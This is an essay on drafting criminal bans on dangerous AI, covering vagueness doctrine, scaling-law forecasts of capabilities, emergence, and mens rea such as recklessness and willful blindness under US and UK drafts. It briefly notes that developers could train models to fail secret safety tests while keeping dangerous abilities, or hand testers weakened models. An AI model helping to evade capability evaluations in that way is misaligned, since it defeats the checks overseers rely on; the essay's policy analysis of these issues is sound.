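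There is good reason to keep the test questions secret. Developers who knew them could train a model to answer them wrongly while leaving its dangerous abilities intact. But people accused of a serious crime must be able to challenge the evidence, and they can hardly do that if they are told only that a secret test showed the model to be dangerous. The draft allows ministers to disclose only general conclusions that don't reveal how the test works. At a trial, the defense would at least need an independent expert who could see the whole test and repeat it on the same model.

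Testing a model can also be illegal. Checking whether an image generator can produce child abuse images may mean producing one, which is a crime in Britain. In November 2025, the British government proposed an exception for authorized developers and child-protection groups. A ban on dangerous AI would need a similar exception. Otherwise, a developer could commit the offense by fine-tuning its model to find out whether it was dangerous.

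### When a law is too vague to enforce

Under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, American courts will strike down a criminal statute if it is so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves police and prosecutors to decide that for themselves. But a law does not fail merely because it uses words of degree. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to the criminal part of antitrust law, which bans unreasonable restraints on trade. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes made a point close to TsviBT's, that people's liberty often depends on whether they judge a matter of degree the way a jury later does.

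The Court explained in *United States v. Williams* (2008) that a law is vague when it is unclear which fact the prosecution has to prove, not when that fact is hard to prove. Whether a model can copy itself to another computer without help may be hard to prove, but the question is reasonably clear. A 40-hour limit with no scoring rule is much vaguer, despite its exact number, because it leaves open whether the prosecutor must prove that the model did the work or only that it got a passing score.

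*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is the most worrying case for the American bill. Federal law imposed longer sentences on people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies, which included crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime and estimate its danger, without considering what the defendant had done. The Court held that this test was too vague, but said that laws under which a jury judges the risk of real conduct are generally acceptable.

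"Sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity" falls somewhere between the two. The jury would have a real model and real test results, but it would also have to imagine a conflict between that model and the human race, decide how everyone would respond, and work out who would win. The government would argue that experts can help with this, and that requiring proof of the developer's knowledge or recklessness would protect developers who were honestly surprised by what their model could do. A judge applying *Johnson* might still find the definition too speculative for a twenty-year sentence. "Exceeds human performance across most domains" has a better chance of being upheld if Congress states which humans and which domains.

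British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights does require crimes to be reasonably clear, but judges apply this requirement leniently. In *R v Misra and Srivastava* (2004), two doctors who had failed to treat a patient's infection challenged their convictions for gross negligence manslaughter, arguing that nobody can know in advance what a jury will consider "gross". The Court of Appeal upheld the convictions. A court that accepts "gross" might well accept "material", although juries know much less about how far a model's hacking ability normally improves between versions than about how a competent doctor behaves.

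## Whether a model's capabilities can be predicted before training

A clear definition gives a developer fair warning only if the developer can tell, before training starts, whether the finished model would be prohibited. Suppose a statute forbids producing a model that can complete at least half of a fixed set of 20-step network attacks without human help, and specifies the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring. A developer planning a ten-week run to train a model with 400 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens wants to know whether the run would be a crime.

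AI companies often forecast the results of their training runs, and they are best at forecasting the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text. They can sometimes forecast a score on a known test, such as a set of programming problems. Under the statute, a developer has to forecast whether the model will cross a specified line in a dangerous skill, perhaps a skill that no smaller model has. A developer can be nearly sure of the loss and still have little idea whether the model can carry out the attacks.

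### Predicting the loss

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, and researchers average this over a large body of text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50 percent would have an average loss of 0.69. At 10 percent, the loss would be 2.3. The average loss never reaches zero in practice, because no one can predict every word a person will write.

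Loss falls in a regular way as developers use bigger models and more data. Researchers call an equation that describes this a scaling law. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and others trained more than 400 models and proposed this one:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and too little data. A developer trains a range of small models, finds the values of E, A, B, α and β that best fit their losses, and then puts the size of the large model into the equation.

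Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the equation to 240 of those runs:

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ D^0.3658

For the planned model, the two penalties come to 0.044 and 0.028, so the predicted loss is 1.89. A model with a hundredth of the parameters and a hundredth of the data would use a ten-thousandth of the compute and have a loss of 2.19. The small model typically assigns the correct token a probability of about 11 percent, and the planned model about 15 percent. The developer cannot tell from either figure whether a model can break into a network.

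The equation can also be wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Hoffmann's fitting software had stopped too early and that the published values were rounded too much. Without the rounding, Hoffmann's version gives the planned model a loss of 1.81 instead of 1.89, based on largely the same experiments. The planned model is also far larger than anything in those experiments, which went up to roughly 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. A developer would do better to fit its own equation to small runs that use the same data and methods as the large run.

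### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI took this approach with GPT-4, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, it used the curve to predict very accurately the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data.

OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on most of HumanEval, a test of Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed) rather than the percentage of problems solved. This measure distinguishes a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts from one that solves it once in 10,000, although both would fail an ordinary test. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by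 difficulty. It reported very accurate predictions for one group and nearly as good ones for four others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The method depends on small models succeeding occasionally. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and noted that very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. A ban on dangerous abilities mostly concerns tasks like those 15, which smaller models can hardly do.

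A trend in smaller models reversed with GPT-4 on a test called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model judges whether someone was right to take a bet. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the model first sees examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, then has to judge a bet that was sensible but lost, or foolish but won. Before GPT-4, models did worse on this test as they got larger, apparently because they learned to look at the outcome instead of the odds. GPT-4 did much better, but a developer extending the earlier trend would have predicted a worse score.

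OpenAI recorded its forecasts of GPT-4's HumanEval performance before training finished, using only information from before the run. A developer trying to comply with a criminal law would need such forecasts before training started.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. The paper lists dozens of examples. In a typical one, scores stay near chance while compute increases many times over, and then rise steeply. The compute at which scores rise can differ between model families. Google's LaMDA models, for example, needed about five times as much as GPT-3 models before they could do arithmetic.

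Experts can also misjudge why a model has failed, and so wrongly expect later models to fail too. GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings. Its developers suggested that its design or training method might be the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, later beat chance without the major design changes they had proposed.

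*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. It reports that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the model's answer matches the correct one exactly, and the other only if the model rates the correct option as most likely. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they tested the models on more problems, small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic did slightly better than chance.

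The mathematics behind this is simple. If a model has to get every step right, and success on one step does not affect the next, then

chance of completing the task = (reliability per step)^(number of steps)

For a task with 20 steps:

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |

Raising the success rate per step from 90 to 98 percent turns a model that usually fails overall into one that usually succeeds. The table simplifies real attacks, in which some steps are harder than others and a good model can notice a mistake and try again. But it shows how a model could seem harmless through most of its development and become dangerous after a fairly ordinary improvement.

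Forecasters can therefore measure the individual steps and predict a smooth curve, but the legal line is still abrupt. The example statute sets the line at a 50 percent success rate, which corresponds to 96.6 percent reliability per step, so an increase from 96.5 to 96.7 percent per step would turn lawful training into a crime.

A legislature could try to avoid this by giving partial credit, but then it would be measuring something other than the danger, because an attacker who completes 19 of the 20 steps may never reach the hospital's computers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones people care about, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

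The scoring argument doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models on two multiple-choice tests as their loss fell. Their performance began to improve when the loss reached a particular level, even when performance was measured by the probability given to the correct answer instead of by counting right and wrong answers. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) points out that multiple-choice scores also depend on the probability a model gives to each wrong answer, so a forecaster has to predict those probabilities as well as the correct answer's.

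### Using other models as evidence

Capabilities are hard to predict partly because each developer trains only a few sizes of model, and a steep curve with only five points looks like a jump. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) avoided this problem by using 77 public models from 21 families. It condensed each model's scores on ordinary tests into three numbers, which roughly represent general ability, reasoning and programming. Together they accounted for about 97 percent of the variation in the scores. Within each family, general ability rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute.

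They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating the three numbers to a more complex skill. In their standard setup, they fitted the curve to 47 weaker models, none trained with more than 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and used it to predict the results of 30 stronger ones. They tested the method on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, using a stricter cutoff for the two arithmetic tasks. The errors were much smaller than in predictions from training compute alone. They published their equations in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, again with good results.

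This method is less useful before training than it sounds. Ruan and colleagues predicted a strong model's performance on the complex skill from that model's own scores on the ordinary tests. A developer does not have those scores before training, so it would first have to forecast them from compute, and any error would carry over into its forecast of the complex skill.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied the harder case in which every available model still performs at or near chance. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that using more examples makes it appear in models that are weaker still. They fine-tuned a small model on different numbers of examples, at various points in its training, and used the results to estimate the point at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning.

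Snell and colleagues made their forecasts using a model with 3 billion parameters and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the ability appeared within 0.1 of the predicted loss. But the method could forecast only a short way ahead. The larger models needed 4.3 times as much compute as the smaller ones on one test, and 3.9, 2.3 and 1.9 times as much on the others. The researchers acknowledge that this is far short of OpenAI's factor of 1,000, though OpenAI was predicting skills that its smaller models already had.

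An error of 0.1 is also large compared with the improvement that remains possible. By the refitted equation, the planned model's loss would be only 0.07 above the level that no amount of training could beat. A forecast that an ability will appear within the next 0.1 drop in loss would therefore cover every larger model anyone could build. Losses on different bodies of text are not strictly comparable, but a margin that works for small models could be useless for very large ones.

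Snell and colleagues also tried a harder programming test on Meta's Llama 2 models, which all failed it nearly every time. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90 percent range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger model of the same kind to check the prediction against. If a developer increases training data in proportion to model size, training a model at the top of that range takes four times as much compute as training one at the bottom.

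To forecast a model's ability to attack networks this way, the developer would have to fine-tune small models to carry out such attacks, so any legal exception for safety testing would need to cover forecasting too.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

More recent research has tested how often performance on a task scales predictably. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) examined models from earlier studies and concluded that performance on a given task usually does not follow a predictable scaling law. A task that scales predictably with one set of training data may not do so with another. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Lourie and others that as few as 39 percent of tasks scale reliably. It also cites more encouraging work, which found that loss matches capability closely if the training data stays the same, even when the model's design changes. A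 developer that switches to better data between its small runs and its large one would lose much of this predictability.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) accounts for the effects of later training by estimating the scores that the best-refined models at each level of compute can reach. These estimates suit a criminal statute better than averages would, because the law would depend on what a model can do when testers bring out its abilities well.

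Some methods can forecast capabilities only after training has begun. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used measures based on records of experts working through tasks to predict test accuracy across an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of existing methods. If this worked for the planned model, the developer could make its forecast after just under four days of the ten-week run and could still stop with most of the money unspent.

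*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) looked for internal warning signs in public models as they learned to copy repeated sequences. It found that a simpler internal mechanism always developed before the ability did. The largest of these models had 410 million parameters and acquired the ability after about 2.1 billion tokens, or roughly 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The planned model would use nine million times as much compute, and nobody knows what the equivalent warning sign would be for the ability to attack networks.

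For their forecasts, the same researchers had planned to say that a model had the ability once it reached half of its own highest score. An odd result late in one model's training made this definition unusable, so they used a fixed score instead. A statute that defined capability relative to a model's own later performance could fail in the same way.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, could predict how scores would change during training runs already under way. Overall, none did reliably better than assuming the score would not change. When progress had stalled, the models tended to predict improvements that did not happen. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol full background information made its errors 27 percent larger.

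Other researchers forecast what the best models will be able to do by a certain date. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods on 38 existing models. They then used release dates to predict models' ratings, which are based on human comparisons, and used those ratings to predict test scores. They forecast that at the start of 2026, AI agents would solve 54 percent of the problems on the software test SWE-Bench Verified with little elicitation, and 87 percent with the best available elicitation methods. They warned that the forecast might be too low because it did not account for recent gains from more inference-time compute. A legislature could use such a forecast to decide when it needs a law in place. The forecast is much less useful for predicting the result of one developer's training run, because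 the date of a run does not determine how good the model will be.

Trends have underestimated at least one dangerous skill, cyber ability. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two models had substantially exceeded its trends for that skill. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from AI experts and experienced forecasters, has found that experts underestimated recent progress. Developers who relied on either kind of forecast would have tended to think their models were safer than they were.

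Uplift is harder to forecast than a test score because the experiments that measure it can take months. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using experiments on older models to work out how changes in ordinary test scores relate to changes in uplift. Researchers could then estimate a new model's uplift without repeating the experiment. The idea is sensible, but it is still only a proposal. It would need separate equations for biology and cyberattack, and enough past experiments to fit them.

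### What a careful developer could state in advance

These methods differ most in how large a model the developer must already have trained. The table applies some of them to the planned model, assuming, generously, that they would work as well at that scale as they did in the original research.

| What the researchers predicted | How far ahead, in compute | Compute already needed for the planned model |
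|---|---|---|
| Loss (OpenAI) | 10,000 times | 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Programming problems that small models sometimes solve (OpenAI) | 1,000 times | 4.8 × 10²² FLOP |
| Test accuracy (Patel and colleagues) | 18 times | 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| An ability not yet present, best case (Snell and colleagues) | 4.3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| An ability not yet present, worst case (Snell and colleagues) | 1.9 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

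In the worst case, the developer would first need to use more than half the planned compute on an earlier model. This is also a problem for very low compute limits. Under the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could legally make only the first two forecasts.

The developer has the best chance of forecasting success at the 20-step network attacks if its smaller models can already do the individual steps. Suppose tests of those models lead it to forecast that the planned model will be 96 percent reliable per step, with a 90 percent interval from 94 to 98. The forecast success rate for a whole attack is then 44 percent, with an interval from 29 to 67. If the errors in the per-step forecast follow a bell curve, the model has about a 31 percent chance of exceeding the legal threshold of 50 percent.

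The developer could honestly report a 31 percent chance of crossing the line, but a small change in the forecast would change that figure greatly. If the central forecast were 97 percent per step instead of 96, the chance would be about 63 percent. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent and that later training will not add more skill than expected. How a 31 percent chance would affect the developer's guilt depends on the mental element of the offense.

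If the smaller models can't do some of the steps at all, the developer has no measured starting point. It could try the fine-tuning method on a model nearly as large as the planned one, or ask experts for an estimate and state that the number is their opinion. For abilities such as disempowering humanity, expert opinion is the only option because there is no series of test results to extrapolate from.

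A regulator would want to know how reliable the developer's past forecasts have been, but large training runs are too rare to provide much of a record. Suppose a developer gave ten runs a 5 percent chance each of crossing the capability threshold, and none did. That would happen 60 percent of the time if the forecasts were right, and 35 percent of the time if the true risk were 10 percent. Ten such results would therefore be weak evidence that the developer had not underestimated the risk by half. Companies could get more data by pooling their records, provided they registered each forecast before the run and forecast results on the same tests.

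Checking a forecast of a model's capabilities requires establishing what the finished model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the science of testing advanced models as not fully mature, and notes that some developers have tested their models and still could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber abilities. A forecast that those models would have no dangerous capabilities would remain unconfirmed even after training.

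## What a developer would have to know to be guilty

Whether a developer with a 31 percent forecast commits a crime by starting the run depends on the mental element in the statute. American lawyers usually take their definitions from the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for states to adapt. It ranks four states of mind. Applied to a crime of producing a model with a forbidden capability, they are:

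1. Purpose: producing the capability is the developer's conscious object.
2. Knowledge: the developer is aware that the training is practically certain to produce it.
3. Recklessness: the developer consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of producing it, in a way that grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would behave.
4. Negligence: the developer should be aware of such a risk, and its failure to notice grossly departs from reasonable care.

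If a statute doesn't name a mental element, the Code requires at least recklessness.

Suppose three developers are each about to train the planned model under the statute against 20-step network attacks. They honestly estimate the chance that it will have the forbidden capability at 2, 20 and 90 percent, respectively. All three want a better general assistant and have no interest in hacking, and all three models turn out to have the capability.

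None of these developers acted with purpose, not even the one that forecast a 90 percent chance of the capability, because none was trying to produce it. A developer that was trying to produce a hacking model would have acted with purpose even if it had forecast only a 2 percent chance of success, much as a person who shoots and kills someone intentionally commits murder even if the shot was likely to miss.

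None of them had knowledge either. Even a 90 percent forecast leaves a one in ten chance that the run stays legal, which is too high a chance for practical certainty. But the Code is less strict when capability is a circumstance of the crime, as in an offense of operating a dangerous model. A person then knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe it doesn't. So a developer that had a 90 percent forecast, finished the model and ran it without testing it could be guilty of knowingly operating a dangerous model, even though it did not knowingly make one.

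That leaves recklessness, which the American bill reportedly requires for its prison terms and the British draft accepts. A 90 percent risk is surely substantial and a 20 percent risk probably is. It is harder to say whether the forecast risk of 2 percent is substantial.

### How grave the danger is

The Code gives no percentage at which a risk becomes substantial, and the same chance of harm can be criminal in one case and not in another. A driver who squeezes into a parking space with a 2 percent chance of scratching the next car is not a criminal, but someone who points a revolver with one bullet in its 50 chambers at a stranger and pulls the trigger is plainly reckless, though the chance is also 2 percent.

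A rough calculation shows how much this matters for AI. Say there is a one in ten chance that someone would misuse the model if it had the forbidden capability, and that the resulting attack on hospitals would kill 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is

chance of the capability × chance of misuse × deaths if misused

which comes to 2 at the lowest forecast, 20 at the middle one and 90 at the highest. If the capability were designing a pandemic virus that could kill a million people, the 2 percent forecast alone would mean 2,000 expected deaths. The figures are invented and no jury would do the sum, but a small chance of the second capability is much worse than a large chance of the first.

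The risk must also be unjustifiable, so the developer's reasons and precautions matter. The developer with the 20 percent forecast might be building tools to defend hospitals, and might filter hacking material out of the data, test the model weekly and keep it on isolated machines. The one with the 2 percent forecast might plan to publish the weights the day training ends. A jury could reasonably think worse of the second developer. Either developer might also argue that a less careful rival would have built the same model anyway. The word "unjustifiable" would allow juries to accept that excuse, so a legislature that does not want them to should rule it out in the statute.

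An honest mistake about the odds can defeat a charge of recklessness. If a software error produced a forecast of 2 percent when the right figure was 20, the developer did not consciously disregard a 20 percent risk. The developer might still be negligent, depending on how bad the error was. A company may also have several forecasts. If the safety team's forecast was 20 percent but the executive who approved the run saw only the training team's forecast of 5 percent, prosecutors could not treat the executive as having known the higher number.

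The Code offers developers one way to get certainty in advance. A person who reasonably relies on an official grant of permission has a defense if the permission turns out to be legally mistaken, but they must prove the reliance. A developer could show its forecast to an agency and get written approval before training. It would have to disclose the forecast honestly, because relying on approval it got by hiding the 20 percent figure would hardly be reasonable.

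### When the crime happens

The mental element has to coincide with the act, which in a result crime can come well before the result. Someone who poisons a drink on Monday is guilty of murder if the victim dies on Friday, even if the poisoner regretted it by Wednesday. But a cook who serves poisonous mushrooms by mistake is not guilty of murder just because he discovers the mistake after dinner.

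The developer's knowledge changes over the ten weeks of training. Suppose it starts with a 20 percent forecast. On day 35 it tests a checkpoint, a saved copy of the half-trained model, and finds that it completes 29 percent of the attacks. The developer raises its forecast to 60 percent and continues training. The model crosses the 50 percent line on day 61, but nobody tests it that day. Training ends on day 70, and in a final test on day 90 the model completes 58 percent of the attacks.

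The start of the run is the fairest time to demand a decision because the developer can still easily avoid the crime, but the forecast is also least reliable then. If the law considered only what the developer knew on the first day, the developer could ignore everything it learned afterwards.

The day 35 checkpoint gives the court better evidence of recklessness. The developer has seen its own model complete many of the attacks and decides again to continue, although stopping would still save half the cost of the run. The prosecution also has to show that the training after the warning produced the capability. It can do so here because the model crossed the threshold on day 61. If the only warning had come on day 65, the training after it could not have produced the capability, which already existed. Investigators would need saved copies of the model from throughout the run to establish the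 order of events.

By day 90, the developer knows what the model can do, but training is over. Knowledge from the final test cannot make the earlier training a knowing crime, though it matters for a separate offense of keeping or running the model after discovering what it can do. The test may not establish which abilities the training produced, since testers who fine-tune a model to bring out an ability may be adding some of it themselves.

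ControlAI's UK draft avoids some of these difficulties. Clause 7 does not require a finished superintelligence, so nobody has to determine the day one appeared. Under clause 10, a person who continues a prohibited activity commits the offense each day it continues. A developer that was not reckless on day 1 could therefore become reckless on day 36, when it continues training despite the checkpoint result.

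### Recklessness in the UK draft

Clause 8 requires a substantial risk that the person's activities could develop a superintelligent system or facilitate the development of one. It also requires that the person failed to give that risk due consideration, or went ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so.

Clause 8 defines recklessness more broadly than English law ordinarily does. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop, assuming the fire would burn itself out, and caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions because a reckless person must be aware of the risk. Under clause 8, a developer can be reckless without ever thinking about the risk, if a reasonable developer in its position would have thought about it. Under the Model Penal Code, that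 would be negligence at most, and only if the developer departed grossly from reasonable behavior, which clause 8 does not require.

The reasonable person in clause 8 shares some of the defendant's characteristics, so a student with one rented chip doesn't have to behave like a large company's safety department. But a company with 20,000 chips would struggle to explain why it had never used them for a few hours to make a forecast.

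Clause 7 rules out good intentions as a defense only to the charge of intentional development, so a developer accused of recklessness could still argue that a reasonable person would have taken the risk for the benefits. Clause 8 also directs the court to consider how foreseeable the risk was from the information the developer had, whether they ignored warnings or test results, and whether they took extra precautions. Precautions for coping with a superintelligence, rather than preventing one, do not count. Locking the finished model in an isolated data center would therefore not count as a precaution, though it might matter a good deal to an American jury deciding whether the risk was justifiable.

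Two further provisions make recklessness easier to prove. The court presumes a substantial risk if the activities resulted in, or were materially connected with, a material improvement in a precursor skill. Failing to follow the government's prescribed precautions is enough to establish reckless disregard, unless there is evidence to the contrary, if the failure happened at the time of the alleged offense and was materially connected with the risk.

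Under the presumption, a court infers how risky a training run was from its result. The result is some evidence of how likely it was. Suppose half of all training runs have a 2 percent chance of producing the improvement and the other half have a 20 percent chance. If the improvement appears, the odds are ten to one that the run was a riskier one. But if only one run in 20 is riskier, the chance that the improvement came from a riskier run falls to 34 percent, and a court that presumed the higher risk would be wrong about two times in three.

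Even a correct inference about the risk would not show what the developer knew. If 100 developers each begin with a sound forecast of a 2 percent chance of the improvement, about two will get it. The presumption applies to those two and not to the other 98, although all 100 made the same decision on the same information. The presumption covers only the first part of clause 8, so the prosecution would still have to show that the two developers failed to consider the risk properly or went ahead unreasonably. But a jury that starts by accepting that the risk was substantial is likely to judge the decision to take it more harshly.

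Most successful training projects would also trigger the presumption, because most new general models are better than the last ones at several of the precursor skills. Inferring a substantial risk of contributing to superintelligence from an improvement in hacking or persuasion is a big jump. The clause does not specify whether the developer can rebut the presumption. A British court would probably allow rebuttal, since the European Court of Human Rights accepts presumptions against defendants only within reasonable limits (*Salabiaku v. France*, 1988), but the drafters should make this explicit. They should also require evidence of what the developer could have foreseen before the presumption takes effect.

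The rule about precautions is fairer because a developer can check in advance whether it is complying, for example by confirming that it has screened its training data. Clause 13 requires the Home Secretary to prescribe methods for that screening, and measures to keep training from rewarding the precursor skills. The precautions must also deal with ordinary abilities that carry over into those skills, as programming does into hacking.

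But failing to take a required precaution normally leads to a fine, while recklessness can lead to life in prison. If an engineer loads last month's filter by mistake and the model becomes better at hacking, the breach is evidence that the developer disregarded the risk, and the improvement establishes that the risk existed. The prosecution could then build a case for a life sentence without any email or forecast showing that anyone saw the danger. Evidence of an honest mistake should defeat the case, but the developer would have to produce it.

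### The individual's defense

Clause 22 extends the crime to people who work on a project. An individual who is wholly or partly responsible for someone else's offense, or who takes part in activities that contribute to it, counts as having committed the offense too. The individual has a defense if they can show

- that they did not intend to take part in activities that would or might amount or contribute to an offense;
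- that they could not reasonably have known they were doing so; and
- that they took all reasonable steps to make sure they were not.

The "and" means they have to show all three. The word "might" makes the second condition especially hard to meet. An engineer who has read a 2 percent forecast of a prohibited outcome knows that the work might contribute to an offense, so the defense fails however careful the engineer was. The engineer can still argue that the prosecution has not proved recklessness, but clause 22 adds nothing to that argument.

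The defense seems more useful for an electrician who maintains the cooling system and knows nothing about the model. The electrician easily meets the first two conditions. The third is awkward, because people do not usually take steps to avoid a crime they have no reason to suspect. A sensible court would hold that the electrician was not reasonably required to take any. The statute would be safer if it made the second condition a complete defense on its own, since someone who could not reasonably have known about the crime does not deserve prison for it.

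Replacing "and" with "or" throughout would go too far, because the first condition would then be enough by itself, and executives could escape a charge of recklessness by showing they never intended harm.

Companies cannot use the defense, and it is also unclear how much an individual must prove to use it. British courts sometimes interpret a duty to "show" something as a duty only to raise some evidence of it, after which the prosecution must disprove it. They might well do so here, given the possible life sentence.

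### Developers that would rather not know

A crime of recklessness can punish a developer for finding out about a risk. If a developer spends a month on forecasts and records a 20 percent risk, that record becomes the prosecution's best evidence. A competitor that trains the same model without a forecast may have only a vague sense of danger, and a jury might find it negligent rather than reckless. A company lawyer might therefore advise against forecasting, and then against testing the checkpoint on day 35.

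Strict liability, which requires no proof of a mental element, would remove this incentive. Katalina Hernández calls it essential in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, provided it attaches to precise precursor capabilities. Her examples are European fines for inadequate data security, European liability for defective products, and American export controls. The first two lead to fines or damages, and the third allows imprisonment only for willful violations. They are good precedents for fining a developer that produces a forbidden model, but not for imprisoning its engineers. The Model Penal Code largely confines strict liability to minor offenses that carry no prison term, and in *Staples* the Supreme Court declined to read it into a serious firearms crime.

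Courts can also apply a doctrine called willful blindness to people who avoid finding things out. The leading American case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), was a civil patent dispute. SEB, a French company, had an American patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong that had no American patent markings and copied everything but its appearance. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that it had copied the design. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and reported no problem.

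The law required Pentalpha to have known that the sales it encouraged infringed a patent. The Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that willful blindness counts as knowledge, as it does in criminal cases. To be willfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate action to avoid learning it. The Court rejected the lower court's looser test, which had required only deliberate indifference to a known risk.

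An AI developer would be acting much as Pentalpha did if it had a 90 percent forecast and sent outside testers a weakened version of its finished model. A court could then treat it as knowing what the finished model could do. Canceling a scheduled hacking test the day before release might also qualify. But the developers with 2 and 20 percent forecasts did not believe there was a high probability, so the doctrine would not apply to them whatever they did to avoid the test. It also would not apply to a developer that never commissioned a test, because that is indifference rather than active avoidance.

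The doctrine therefore does not cover a developer that avoids forecasting from the beginning, because that developer never forms a belief about the probability. It also does little to help prosecutors under a recklessness statute, since anyone who meets the doctrine's two conditions has already disregarded a substantial risk. The broad wording of clause 8 works better here, because a company that could easily have made a forecast and chose not to has failed to give the risk due consideration.

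A legislature could keep the ordinary, narrower meaning of recklessness for the serious crime and separately require a forecast before every large training run, with a fine for failing to make one. It would also have to stop companies from producing worthless forecasts. American biologists have worked under a similar rule, though the penalty for breaking it is losing funding, not going to prison.

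### A forecast test for dangerous pathogens

In May 2024, the White House released a policy for federally funded research that might make pathogens more dangerous (United States Government, 2024). It had to cover experiments whose results nobody yet knew, so it relied heavily on whether an outcome was "reasonably anticipated". The policy defined this to mean that scientists with relevant expertise would generally expect the outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood". They did not need high confidence, but outcomes that were technically possible and highly unlikely did not count.

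The policy required closer oversight of an experiment if it involved a listed or potentially pandemic pathogen, was reasonably anticipated to produce certain outcomes, such as easier spread between people, and could pose a significant threat. Likelihood and severity were therefore separate tests, whereas a jury deciding on recklessness weighs them together.

Under this standard, AI forecasts of 20 and 90 percent would clearly count as reasonably anticipated. Two percent is unclear, because one expert might call it non-trivial and another highly unlikely. The test depends on what experts in general would expect rather than what the researcher believed, so a researcher gains nothing by refusing to think about the question.

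In practice, though, the project's lead scientist made the first assessment. Biosafety Now's *New USG DURC policy* objected that this scientist also had to write the risk-benefit analysis, which a committee at the same institution then approved. The article noted that a 2015 analysis of such research by consultants ran to more than 1,000 pages. It also objected that the department funding the work would be deciding matters of national security. An AI company that wrote and approved its own forecasts would have the same conflict of interest, with far more money at stake.

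The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that led agencies to revise or replace it, according to *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework*, a page from the health department's emergency preparedness office (ASPR). The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, and the National Institutes of Health announced it on 28 July (Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*).

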